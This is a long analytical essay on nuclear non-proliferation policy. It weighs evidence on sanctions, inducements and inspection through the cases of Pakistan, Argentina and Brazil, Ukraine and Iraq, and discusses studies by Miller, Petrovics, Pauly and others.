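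In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation*, Miller (2014) reports that dependent states became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the sanctions policies began, and that this deterrent effect largely explains the decline in new programmes. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

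Miller extended the argument in a book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which Saunders and colleagues reviewed. The book measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. By its count, sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases (about 14 per cent) once a programme had begun.

### How a working threat produces a bad record

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Twelve states are considering a weapons programme. Six depend on the United States, so they would lose 8 under sanctions. The other six trade little with it and receive no aid, so they would lose only 2. In each group, the states value the programme at 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. If nobody threatens sanctions, all twelve start.

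If the United States makes a credible threat and lifts sanctions on any state that stops, five of the six dependent states never start. The sixth goes ahead because it values a bomb at 9 and would lose only 8. All six insulated states also go ahead, since even the least interested of them values a bomb at 3 and would lose only 2.

Seven states therefore start programmes and are sanctioned. None of them stops, because each had already decided that the programme was worth the penalty. A historian studying the sanctions the United States imposed would find seven failures and no successes, even though the threat of sanctions had cut the number of programmes from twelve to seven.

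Because of this selection effect, a low success rate for imposed sanctions cannot show that threatening them is useless.

Sanctions can also occasionally succeed in this example. Suppose the dependent state that values the programme at 6 thinks the United States is bluffing. It starts the programme, suffers sanctions costing 8, and stops. The success rate is then one in eight, or 12.5 per cent, which happens to be close to Miller's 14 per cent.

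South Korea and Taiwan fit this account, since both began their programmes before Congress passed the laws. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, notes that a state can also misjudge the penalty by expecting only American sanctions and then facing sanctions from many countries at once. He reports that Miller uses this to explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down.

The argument provides little guidance on how to stop a determined state that has already started a weapons programme. In the example, raising the cost to the insulated states from 2 to 4 would deter one of them, leave another indifferent, and hardly affect the state that values the programme at 9.

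### Pakistan and the years of waivers

Pakistan depended on American aid but built a bomb anyway. Paul describes how the Carter administration ended aid in April 1979, as the Symington and Glenn amendments required. These laws penalised countries that acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting the required safeguards. Washington also persuaded France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant. The case resembled South Korea's up to this point, except that Pakistan refused to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, the condition for restoring aid.

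In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a base for the guerrillas fighting the Soviet army. It waived the penalties and resumed military aid. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this until October 1990, when Bush refused. The Soviet army had left Afghanistan the year before. According to Paul, the United States then suspended arms and economic aid worth $600 million. Pakistan continued its programme and tested weapons in 1998.

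The waivers spared Pakistan sanctions during the years in which it made much of its progress. Its leaders also learned from them that Washington would tolerate a weapons programme when it needed something else more. By the time sanctions returned, Pakistan had most of what it wanted, and the United States was asking it to give up a finished capability rather than to refrain from building one.

Miller uses Pakistan alongside Taiwan to argue that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had not expected them. Because of the waivers, Pakistan is mainly evidence of what happens when the threat stops being credible. But Pakistan also had a stronger motive, which may be part of the explanation. Paul stresses that its leaders saw India as an enormous threat, and they had no American troops on their soil to reassure them.

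The aid Pakistan received in the 1980s was not a real test of inducements either, because Pakistan expected to receive it whether or not it stopped its weapons programme. Andrew Coe, in the reviews by Saunders and colleagues, argues that an inducement mirrors a sanction and should work when generous and credible. Miller replies that he never claimed inducements were generally weaker than sanctions, and that a better offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked on Pakistan.

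Pakistan also shows how disagreement within the sanctioning government can weaken the threat of sanctions. Congress wrote laws to bind presidents who had other priorities, but the presidents found ways round them. Bell et al. (2023) name domestic consensus as a foundation of successful American non-proliferation policy, because it makes the country's commitments credible over the long term.

### Did the threat deter anyone?

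Miller's argument depends on which states refrained and when, so anything else that changed at about the same time could weaken it. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and Fuhrmann suggests that it might account for part of the change. Miller's statistical models control for whether each state had ratified the treaty, but they cannot easily separate the effect of the treaty's existence from that of the American laws, because the two periods overlap so much. Miller points out that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone was evidently not enough.

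Supplier countries also began to coordinate their export controls in the mid-1970s. According to Miller, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. Export controls do not easily explain this difference, because they applied to both groups.

Jayita Sarkar doubts that American policy was ever as firm as Miller suggests. Besides Pakistan, she cites the Carter administration's waivers for nuclear fuel shipments to India and Washington's silence after a suspected South African test in 1979. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but maintains that it became much stricter. Uneven enforcement weakens the claim that every dependent state faced a credible threat, though a penalty that seemed likely but not certain might well deter a state.

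His measure of dependence also reflects American protection. A country with American troops and military aid has more to lose from sanctions, but it is also safer and so has less need of a bomb. The same figures could therefore be evidence that security assurances work. Comparing the years before and after the laws helps separate the two explanations, since many of these countries had American protection throughout. It does not do so fully, because a threat to remove protection can only work on countries that have it.

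Direct evidence of what the target governments were thinking would help more than another statistical model. Macdonald notes that the book often infers from a target's compliance that the threat was credible, and Miller concedes that it could have used more primary sources from inside those governments. Very few programmes are left to count after 1980, so moving the start date of one or two could noticeably change the result.

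### Petrovics's comparison of policies

Miller mainly studies which states start a programme. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics studies what influences states that already have one, and compares ten policies rather than sanctions alone. Earlier studies often grouped inducements together and compared them with coercion as a whole, which can hide the effect of a useful inducement among ineffective ones.

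The data run from 1945 to 2012, and each observation is one country in one year. Petrovics records which policies the country faced and whether its score for enrichment and reprocessing plants rose or fell the following year. The score adds up the country's plants, counting a laboratory as 1, a pilot plant as 2 and a commercial plant as 3. A fall counts as roll-back and a rise as proliferation. The statistical model estimates each policy's effect, holding the others constant and allowing for the period and the country's past behaviour.

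In the unadjusted data, countries rolled back their nuclear programmes in 12 per cent of the years in which they had a civil nuclear cooperation agreement, under which another state supplies peaceful nuclear technology, and in 5 per cent of the years without one. They did so in 6 per cent of the years in which they faced sanctions over the programme and in 9 per cent of the years without such sanctions.

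The figures below give the paper's adjusted results as odds ratios, converted from its coefficients, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors. An odds ratio of 1 means that the policy has no effect, and 2 means that it doubles the odds of the outcome.

| Policy | Roll-back | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions over the nuclear programme | 1.28 (0.55–2.98) | 1.07 (0.53–2.17) |
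| Threat of military force | 1.31 (0.18–9.67) | 2.25 (0.86–5.87) |
| Militarised dispute | 2.80 (1.44–5.45) | 1.90 (1.07–3.35) |
| Reduced diplomatic ties | 1.31 (0.80–2.14) | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) |
| Increased diplomatic ties | 1.15 (0.73–1.81) | 1.23 (0.83–1.83) |
| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | 1.80 (1.15–2.83) | 1.22 (0.71–2.11) |
| Limited defence agreement | 1.75 (0.68–4.49) | 1.38 (0.75–2.53) |
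| Foreign aid | 1.04 (0.57–1.91) | 1.21 (0.87–1.69) |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation is the most effective way to encourage roll-back and that coercion carries the greatest risk of backfiring. The result for nuclear cooperation agreements supports the conclusion about cooperation. An odds ratio of 1.8 would raise a country's chance of rolling back in a given year from, for example, 5 per cent to nearly 9 per cent. Limited defence agreements, which include promises not to attack, have a similar estimate, but the interval is wide enough to include no effect or a harmful one.

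The case against sanctions is much weaker than the conclusion suggests. Their estimated effect on programme expansion is close to zero, and the interval runs from halving the odds to doubling them. These figures do not show whether sanctions backfire or are harmless. The estimate for military threats looks more alarming, but the data contain only 26 country-years with such a threat, six of which were followed by expansion.

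Militarised disputes had the largest estimated effect on roll-back, but they also raised the odds of expansion. Petrovics discusses this as the effect of military force and cites Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. But countries were targets in such disputes in 706 of the 954 country-years in the raw comparison, so the category must consist mostly of lesser clashes, and the estimate is a poor basis for predicting the effect of an air strike.

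The size of the estimates also depends heavily on the model. In an earlier set of slides, *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, Petrovics reported odds ratios for nuclear cooperation agreements of 6.4 for roll-back and 5.4 for expansion, compared with 1.80 and 1.22 in the paper. The slides used a different statistical method and a sample that left out the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

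The United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, Britain, France and China seem to account for much of the roll-back in the paper. The raw comparison contains 77 country-years of roll-back, while the appendix lists only 45 for all other states combined. If the two tables count the same way, at least 32 of the 77 must come from those five powers. When an established nuclear power closes a surplus plant, it is unlikely to be responding to another country's offer of civil nuclear technology, and the closure provides little evidence about how to persuade a country like Pakistan.

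### What counts as success

The quantitative studies disagree partly because they count different things. The 22 cases in Miller's book are all sanctions against existing programmes. Pauly's count, which has a much higher success rate, includes partial concessions and threats that did not have to be carried out. Paul's list, with two successes in eleven cases, includes disputes over safeguards with Japan and the European Community.

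Whether American pressure on Taiwan counts as a success depends on the year in which it is assessed. Paul codes the pressure of 1976–77 as a success, but the weapons work was under way again in 1987, and the reactor was shut by 1989. A verifiable limit has to hold at all three dates, so the pressure of the 1970s is better described as having delayed the work.

Success can also mean something short of stopping the programme. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a 2026 study, argues that the NPT worked in North Korea up to 2003 because inspectors exposed the violations, which made a response possible. That is a reasonable standard for the inspectors, whose job was to detect cheating, but it is too generous for policy towards North Korea, since the country went on to build weapons.

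Petrovics's measure records small yearly changes that studies of final outcomes miss. But because it counts plants, it can miss the cancellation of one that was only planned. South Korea never began building the plant it had ordered from France, so giving it up would not have reduced the total. The data may therefore miss one of the clearest successes of American pressure. The measure also does not show whether inspectors could confirm a reduction.

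South Korea also raises a problem for the cooperation result. It already had a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States when Washington threatened its reactor loans. If a country in that position closes a plant, the closure can appear in the data as an effect of the agreement, even though the country acted because it feared losing the benefits. Cooperation may encourage roll-back by reassuring a government, as Petrovics argues, or by giving its partner benefits to withdraw.

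Selection can also make cooperation look more effective than it is, because suppliers prefer to sign nuclear agreements with countries they trust, and those countries may already have lost interest in weapons. Petrovics measures each policy a year before its outcome, so an agreement signed after a closure can't be counted as its cause. But the one-year gap does little to correct for selection if both sides could already see where the programme was heading.

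One way to test for this is to compare each country only with itself, in years with and without a given policy, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. Petrovics runs such a model in the appendix, where the odds ratio for nuclear cooperation agreements falls to about 1.5 (interval 0.9 to 2.6) and almost no policy has a statistically significant effect. Petrovics attributes this to splitting a small sample too finely. That may be right, but the estimate would also shrink if cooperation had gone mainly to countries already inclined to stop, and there are too few data to distinguish the two explanations.

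## Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine: limits reached mainly by agreement

Argentina and Brazil refused to join the NPT, built uranium enrichment plants in secret, and then opened them to each other's inspectors. Ukraine gave up one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals within five years of independence. Cortright and Lopez argue that inducements and conciliatory gestures mattered more than coercion in all three countries. The order of events in each country helps test that claim.

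### From rivalry to inspection

Argentina began nuclear work in the 1950s, and Brazil tried to catch up. Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, attributes the race more to prestige than to fear, since the two countries had last fought each other in the 1820s. Both rejected the NPT as unfair because it let a few powers keep nuclear weapons while requiring everyone else to accept inspection. They admitted inspectors to plants built with foreign help but would not open their whole programmes.

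In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil quarrelled over Itaipu, a dam that Brazil was building with Paraguay on the Paraná river, just upstream from Argentina. During the same years both began secret work on enrichment and reprocessing. They settled the river dispute in 1979, and in May 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, though it achieved little at first. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, at a plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Brazil made a similar announcement in 1987, with each government telling the other before it told the public.

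Argentina's elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office in December 1983, and Brazil's civilian president, José Sarney, took office in March 1985. That month Argentina proposed mutual inspections. Sarney, who still needed the support of Brazil's armed forces, declined but agreed to a joint working group. Alfonsín showed him Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Sarney showed Alfonsín Brazil's plant at Iperó in April 1988. Enrichment specialists also visited both plants. According to Carasales, the documents the two countries signed before 1989 often mentioned confidence but never inspection or control.

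Presidential tours of nuclear plants could reassure a neighbour but could not establish how much uranium the plants held. The next presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed in November 1990 to set up a common system of nuclear accounting. In July 1991 their governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons and "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which both countries had previously claimed the right to conduct. The treaty established a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). That December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party safeguards agreement, which entered into force in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

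Neither Argentina nor Brazil gave up enrichment. Their agreements restrict how they may use nuclear material but not how much they may produce, so the agreements' value depends on how likely inspectors are to notice a diversion in time.

### How the two countries inspect each other

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian ABACC officer, explained the procedure in a 1996 talk transcribed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. ABACC kept a list of about 70 experts, half from each country, and called on them as needed. It tried to pair a safeguards specialist, who checked the records and measured the material, with someone who knew that type of plant well enough to spot an undeclared change in its design.

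Staff at ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro photographed a unique mark inside each metal seal before an inspector used it. When the seal came back, they cut it open and compared the mark with the photograph. Samples from Brazilian plants went to Argentine laboratories, and vice versa.

ABACC also carried out unannounced inspections at the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant. An Argentine officer planned each one and kept the date from Marzo, his Brazilian counterpart. The inspectors needed about three days to travel and prepare, but the operator learned of the visit only when they arrived. It could then delay them for no more than two hours. Unlike standard NPT safeguards, the four-party agreement also covers military activities, so the inspectors could enter a naval base.

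An operator once refused to give inspectors information they needed. ABACC told its four commissioners, the foreign minister took the matter to the country's president, and the inspectors had the information within a week. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, whose board might not meet for three months. But such a quick response depended on presidents who wanted the system to work, and Marzo admitted he did not know what would happen if relations between the two countries deteriorated.

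Two governments that inspect only each other could also collude. Carasales accepts that outsiders cannot rule this out without an independent inspectorate. ABACC and the IAEA must therefore reach separate conclusions without duplicating work, and Marzo complained that these requirements conflicted. Five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a small laboratory with a few kilograms of uranium. The two agencies now inspect jointly. ABACC lists 77 facilities under safeguards, 51 in Argentina and 26 in Brazil.

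Hidden plants are harder to deal with. In 1996 Marzo expected Argentina and Brazil to refuse the IAEA access to a factory that made centrifuges, because it would never contain nuclear material. Yet such a factory could supply a secret enrichment plant. He was reassured that the nuclear community was small and that almost everyone who knew how to enrich uranium also worked for ABACC as an adviser or inspector. That would make a secret plant harder to hide, but would do little to stop a determined government from hiding one.

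### Denial or reassurance

A 1978 US law blocked nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their facilities, and the US government persuaded West Germany to deny Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Argentine and Brazilian economies then deteriorated. Hawks can argue that the export restrictions made both countries' nuclear programmes too expensive. Carasales concedes that alternative suppliers became harder to use as money ran short and exporting countries tightened their rules, but he finds no evidence that this was a major cause of the change in policy.

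As an Argentine ambassador, he had reason to play down foreign pressure, but the chronology partly supports him. Both governments responded to the 1978 law by speeding up their own enrichment work, some of it in secret, and both succeeded. The restrictions therefore raised the cost of the programmes but also helped to push them out of inspectors' sight.

The visits probably did more to prevent a spiral of fear between Argentina and Brazil than to reverse one. In the mid-1980s, for example, the discovery of shafts at Cachimbo in Brazil that looked like a nuclear test site could have caused much more alarm if the two governments had not been talking. Doves can argue that the visits removed each country's motive for building a bomb, which in the spiral model would be fear of the other. But Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, questioned former officials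 from both countries about declassified documents and found less fear than the model requires. Some Brazilian officers wanted a bomb, but they were few and isolated, and neither government seems to have expected the other to be able to build one soon.

Shared resentment of American policy also brought Argentina and Brazil together. In 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, suggested the solution, which was for the two countries to inspect each other. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the idea at once, but Argentina kept returning to it.

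Cooperation began under military rule, when generals signed the 1980 agreement, but civilian government helps to explain why it deepened. Alfonsín's party doubted that Argentina needed nuclear power and cut the programme's budget, and the armed forces had lost much of their influence after defeat in the 1982 Falklands War.

Foreign pressure had more influence on the decision to bring in the IAEA. By 1990, according to Carasales, both governments had realised that other countries would not trust a purely bilateral arrangement, and Menem wanted closer relations with Washington. Marzo recalled that the technicians who designed the mutual inspections that year had heard nothing about international safeguards, and were surprised when their governments told them to negotiate with the IAEA. The dovish account therefore better explains why Argentina and Brazil opened their plants to each other, while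 the hawkish account better explains why they accepted IAEA safeguards.

### Ukraine's bargain

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine, or about 1,800 by Cortright and Lopez's count. Ukraine had pledged to become a non-nuclear state, but in 1993 members of its parliament began to argue for keeping the weapons. The United States had already offered economic aid in return for dismantling some of the missiles. It then joined Russia in negotiating a larger deal.

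Under the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), signed by the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents, Ukraine would send all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the highly enriched uranium in them with fuel for its nuclear power stations. Within ten months Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads, and Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States would advance Russia $60 million towards the cost and deduct it from payments due for Russian weapons uranium. It would also give Ukraine at least $175 million in aid to dismantle nuclear forces and store nuclear material safely.

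The exchange took place in instalments, so neither country had to trust the other with everything at once. If the fuel had stopped arriving after the first 200 warheads left, Ukraine would still have had roughly nine-tenths of the arsenal. In the compliance inequality, the instalments raised r, the chance that the promised benefits would arrive.

Ukraine also came under pressure. According to *Budapest Memorandum*, an online encyclopedia article, President Clinton stopped in Kyiv on his way to the signing and found that Ukraine was having second thoughts. He told President Leonid Kravchuk that refusing to sign would risk major damage to relations with the United States. He was threatening isolation rather than specific sanctions, but that was serious for a new state that needed Western money and support.

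The last warheads left Ukraine for Russia in June 1996. Under the 1994 deal, Ukrainian representatives could watch Russia dismantle warheads to check that they were not being added to the Russian arsenal. The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons let American inspectors check the missiles and silos in Ukraine. Verification was easier than in most nuclear cases because Russia had inherited the Soviet records and knew how many warheads to expect.

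### What the assurances were worth

On 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force, economic coercion or nuclear weapons against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons. If any other question arose about the commitments, they only had to consult.

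None of the other signatories to the Budapest Memorandum had promised to defend Ukraine. During the negotiations, American lawyers insisted on the word "assurance", which they considered weaker than "guarantee". Later accounts sometimes miss this distinction. For example, Polskie Radio (2025), marking the memorandum's anniversary, described Ukraine as having exchanged its arsenal for "security guarantees".

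Russia broke its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. During the Crimean crisis, Budjeryn (2014), in *The Budapest Memorandum*, asked what the assurances were worth and how Ukraine could invoke them. The memorandum offered little beyond consultation. Ukraine registered it with the United Nations in October 2014, almost twenty years after signing it, but this gave Ukraine no new way to enforce the assurances. Britain and the United States later imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine weapons, though the memorandum required neither.

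The benefits Ukraine could collect at the time were more reliable than the promise about its borders. Ukraine could receive fuel as it gave up warheads, and Russia could not take the fuel back once Ukrainian reactors had used it. The border promise had to last indefinitely, and after 1996 Ukraine had no warheads to withhold if Russia broke it. Cortright and Lopez, writing before the invasions, thought the assurances had been extremely valuable to Ukraine's leaders. That may well be why the leaders signed, but it doesn't show that the assurances protected the country.

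A government asked to disarm now has good reason to doubt a promise of security, especially from the state it fears most. Libya's government agreed to disarm in 2003 and fell in 2011 after a NATO bombing campaign, which is another reason for doubt. An assurance is more believable when the state giving it commits resources to it, as the United States does by keeping troops in South Korea.

The agreement worked for the governments that wanted Ukraine to disarm. Ukraine has had no nuclear weapons for thirty years, including more than four years of full-scale war. But the next agreement of this kind will be harder to reach, because other states have seen that Ukraine was invaded after it disarmed.

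### Whether Ukraine could have used the weapons

People who regret the deal usually assume that the warheads would have deterred Russia. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed a nuclear deterrent against a Russian attack.

Sceptics argue that Ukraine never had a working nuclear deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and the Soviet Union had designed the long-range missiles to hit the United States rather than targets in neighbouring Russia. The warheads also needed regular maintenance, which the 1994 deal left to Russia. But Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons, as well as engineers and factories that had built some of the missiles. With enough time, it might have bypassed the locks or reused the nuclear material in its own warheads.

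Nobody can know whether Ukraine could have acquired a usable deterrent, because it never tried. Trying would have been dangerous, since Russia would have had a reason to attack before Ukraine succeeded, and Western governments would probably have withdrawn their support. Ukraine is better described as giving up a chance to acquire a usable deterrent than as giving up a deterrent, which helps explain why it accepted fairly little in return.

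### Why these agreements were easier to reach

None of the three countries had to give up a bomb it could already use. According to Carasales, Argentina and Brazil had never started a weapons programme. The new governments of all three countries wanted economic recovery and better relations abroad, and a nuclear weapon would have made both harder to achieve. In the inequality, v was low, and other governments already had reasons to provide the main benefits of complying.

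Inspection was also less dangerous for Argentina and Brazil. Brazil's navy had secrets to protect, but Argentina was not planning to attack the base, and Brazilian inspectors saw Argentina's plants in return. Iraq, North Korea and Iran faced demands for access from governments they thought might bomb or try to overthrow them. The danger of being inspected, e, is much higher for such states, and an enemy's promise of relief is harder to believe.

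Carasales was cautious about applying the South American model to the Koreas, South Asia or the Middle East. He thought it highly improbable that two countries could build confidence over nuclear matters while almost everything else pointed to conflict. Argentina and Brazil had settled their river dispute first, and they negotiated nuclear policy alongside about thirty protocols on economic integration. Ukraine disarmed while it still feared Russia, but only with the United States as a partner in the deal, which left Ukraine's conflict with Russia unresolved.

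## Iraq and Libya: two states disarmed under sanctions

Iraq and Libya both gave up nuclear and chemical weapons programmes while under economic sanctions. Unlike Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine, they had governments that the United States had at some point tried to remove. Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991, yet the sanctions continued for twelve years and ended only after an American-led invasion. Libya agreed to disarm in December 2003, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions within a year. Much of this difference was due to the terms on which each government could expect sanctions relief.

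### The terms set for Iraq

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Saddam Hussein responded by putting more resources into the nuclear programme and hiding it better, according to Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of *The Art of Coercion*. His scientists avoided foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies and worked on several methods of enriching uranium at once. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel ordered the scientists to build a bomb within six months. American bombing in early 1991 wrecked much of this work before the US government knew how far the work had got.

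The UN had banned almost all trade with Iraq because of its invasion of Kuwait. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (April 1991) kept the ban in force and tied it to disarmament. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. It then had to admit inspectors and accept long-term monitoring.

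The resolution set separate conditions for lifting different sanctions. Other countries could buy Iraqi goods again, including oil, once the Council had approved a compensation programme for Kuwait's losses and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. The condition for lifting the ban on selling goods to Iraq was vaguer. The Council would review this ban, which exempted medicine and food notified to its sanctions committee, every sixty days in light of "the policies and practices of the Government of Iraq". The arms embargo would last until the Council decided otherwise. The Council could therefore have let Iraq export oil again while keeping the embargo and the monitors. But either the United States or Britain, the governments that trusted Saddam least, could veto that decision.

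### How the inspectors worked

The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and an IAEA team dealt with the nuclear one. Both began with Iraq's declarations, but UNSCOM could also name undeclared sites for inspection. This gave the inspectors far more access than ordinary safeguards did.

Inspectors also searched for documents. In September 1991 they found papers describing Iraq's work on nuclear weapons, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days to stop them taking the papers away. Such evidence helped in later confrontations. Iraq admitted planning a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat after inspectors presented evidence of it. At Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on bomb design, the inspector David Kay told officials to explain the site's purpose properly or lose its eight buildings. Saddam let the inspectors destroy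 the buildings.

Iraq took great care to protect some secrets. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran its centrifuge research, had to disguise the laboratory at Rashdiya. Pauly recounts that workers stripped the building, removed the topsoil, and built an exact copy with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

By its own count, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA removed the highly enriched reactor fuel that Iraq had meant to use in its crash programme to build a nuclear bomb. In October 1991, the UN Security Council approved a long-term monitoring plan that allowed UNSCOM to keep naming new sites to inspect and flying over the country. Iraq rejected the plan as a breach of its sovereignty until November 1993. It then accepted in the hope of immediate relief from sanctions, but they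 remained in place.

### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

After the war, Saddam at first wanted to resume the centrifuge work. He changed his mind because Resolution 687 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, so a breach could bring another attack. In 1991 he ordered the destruction of Iraq's undeclared weapons and most of the records. On Kamel's advice, Iraq told the inspectors only what it thought they already knew. Saddam expected the inspectors to finish quickly and find nothing that contradicted the false declarations.

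Iraq's decision to destroy the weapons without inspectors present was disastrous. Had inspectors been there, they could have counted the weapons. Instead, Iraq had to deny that many had existed and later, when the inspectors knew otherwise, persuade them that the weapons were gone.

In August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads for Scud missiles, the crash effort to build a bomb, and a secret purchasing network in Europe. He also said that Iraq had destroyed its weapons on his orders. Officials in Baghdad listed everything he knew and decided to admit it. They packed documents, microfiches and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. Iraq could then blame him for the concealment.

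A CIA review in 2004 concluded that the henhouse papers were a genuine attempt at disclosure and that major concealment ended in 1995. Western governments concluded the opposite at the time, since Iraq had hidden whole programmes from inspectors for four years. UNSCOM began investigating Iraq's methods of concealment and asked to enter more military sites and Saddam's palaces. This looked to Saddam like preparation for overthrowing him.

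### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq faced what Braut-Hegghammer (2020) calls the "cheater's dilemma". If the government revealed more about its past weapons work, other countries would trust it less and be less likely to lift sanctions, but they would not lift them if it kept denying the work. She adds that Saddam struggled to control his officials, which made the dilemma harder to resolve. Some feared that disclosing a secret would anger him even after he had authorised the disclosure.

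The inspectors' suspicion was reasonable. In an invented example, inspectors think there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is hiding weapons, and that their searches would find hidden weapons 80 per cent of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance that weapons remain falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 per cent. Then a defector reveals an old programme that they had missed, and they now think their searches would find weapons only half the time. On that estimate, the chance that weapons remain after the same fruitless search is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 33 per cent. The inspectors therefore have good reason to be twice as suspicious, even though the state has become more open and its weapons are gone.

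Records of the destruction could have reduced the doubt about whether Iraq had disarmed. In November 1995 the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that the inspectors had proved Iraq made 200 biological bombs, so Iraq now had to prove that it had destroyed them. Inspectors can establish production from purchase orders and suppliers' accounts. Secret destruction may leave no similar records, so if 50 bombs are unaccounted for, inspectors can't tell from the records whether Iraq blew them up or buried them intact.

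Pauly argues that Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraq's internal problems too much. Using recordings of Saddam's meetings, he finds that Iraq disclosed information when it thought its opponents already had it, and hid information when it feared that disclosure would bring further punishment. The two explanations complement each other. Until 1995 Iraq was lying, and it is hard to see why other governments should have declared it disarmed. After Kamel's defection, Washington's refusal to promise sanctions relief explains more of what went wrong.

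Another explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried about showing Iran his weakness. Pauly finds no new support for this in the Iraqi records, where Saddam's advisers discuss how to get the sanctions lifted. The recordings are better evidence than a prison interview of what Saddam thought in the 1990s, although he could have had both concerns.

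### Sanctions with or without inspectors

In May 1991, a month after Resolution 687, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam was in power. That August, Saddam complained to advisers that he had got nothing for his concessions, "not even a piece of bread". France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance by lifting the sanctions in stages, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to try to force the Council to end the sanctions, then backed down. He wanted relief badly, which suggests that he could not comfortably ignore the sanctions.

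In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, and she called for a change of government. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's removal official policy. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM, later acknowledged that his strategy depended on credible sanctions relief and that providing it would have done American leaders too much political damage.

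Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. By 1998 he had no weapons left to give up, so the danger of being inspected was almost the only drawback of complying. But if the sanctions would stay whatever he did, r in the compliance inequality was zero, and that danger alone was reason enough to keep the inspectors out.

Iraq stopped cooperating with UN inspectors in August 1998, briefly relented in November when the United States and Britain threatened to attack, and then obstructed the inspectors again. They withdrew on 16 December, shortly before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. Later accounts often say, wrongly, that Saddam expelled them. The raids did not bring them back, and nobody inspected Iraq's suspected weapons sites under the UN's disarmament mandate for almost four years.

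In November 2002, with American forces gathering, Iraq readmitted inspectors under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain their return, because Saddam had little hope of relief. Hawks can fairly credit the threat of invasion for it. The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about thirty kilometres and had Iraq start destroying them, but they found no stockpiles. President George W. Bush had said in April 2002 that Saddam had to go. The last American demand was that Saddam leave the country, and Bush said privately that the troops would go in even if he did.

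After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country more freely than any UN inspector had been able to. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had dismantled its programmes in the 1990s. In its 2004 report, written under Charles Duelfer, the group also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild some of them once the sanctions ended, though it found no formal plan to do so.

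### Whether sanctions worked, and what they cost

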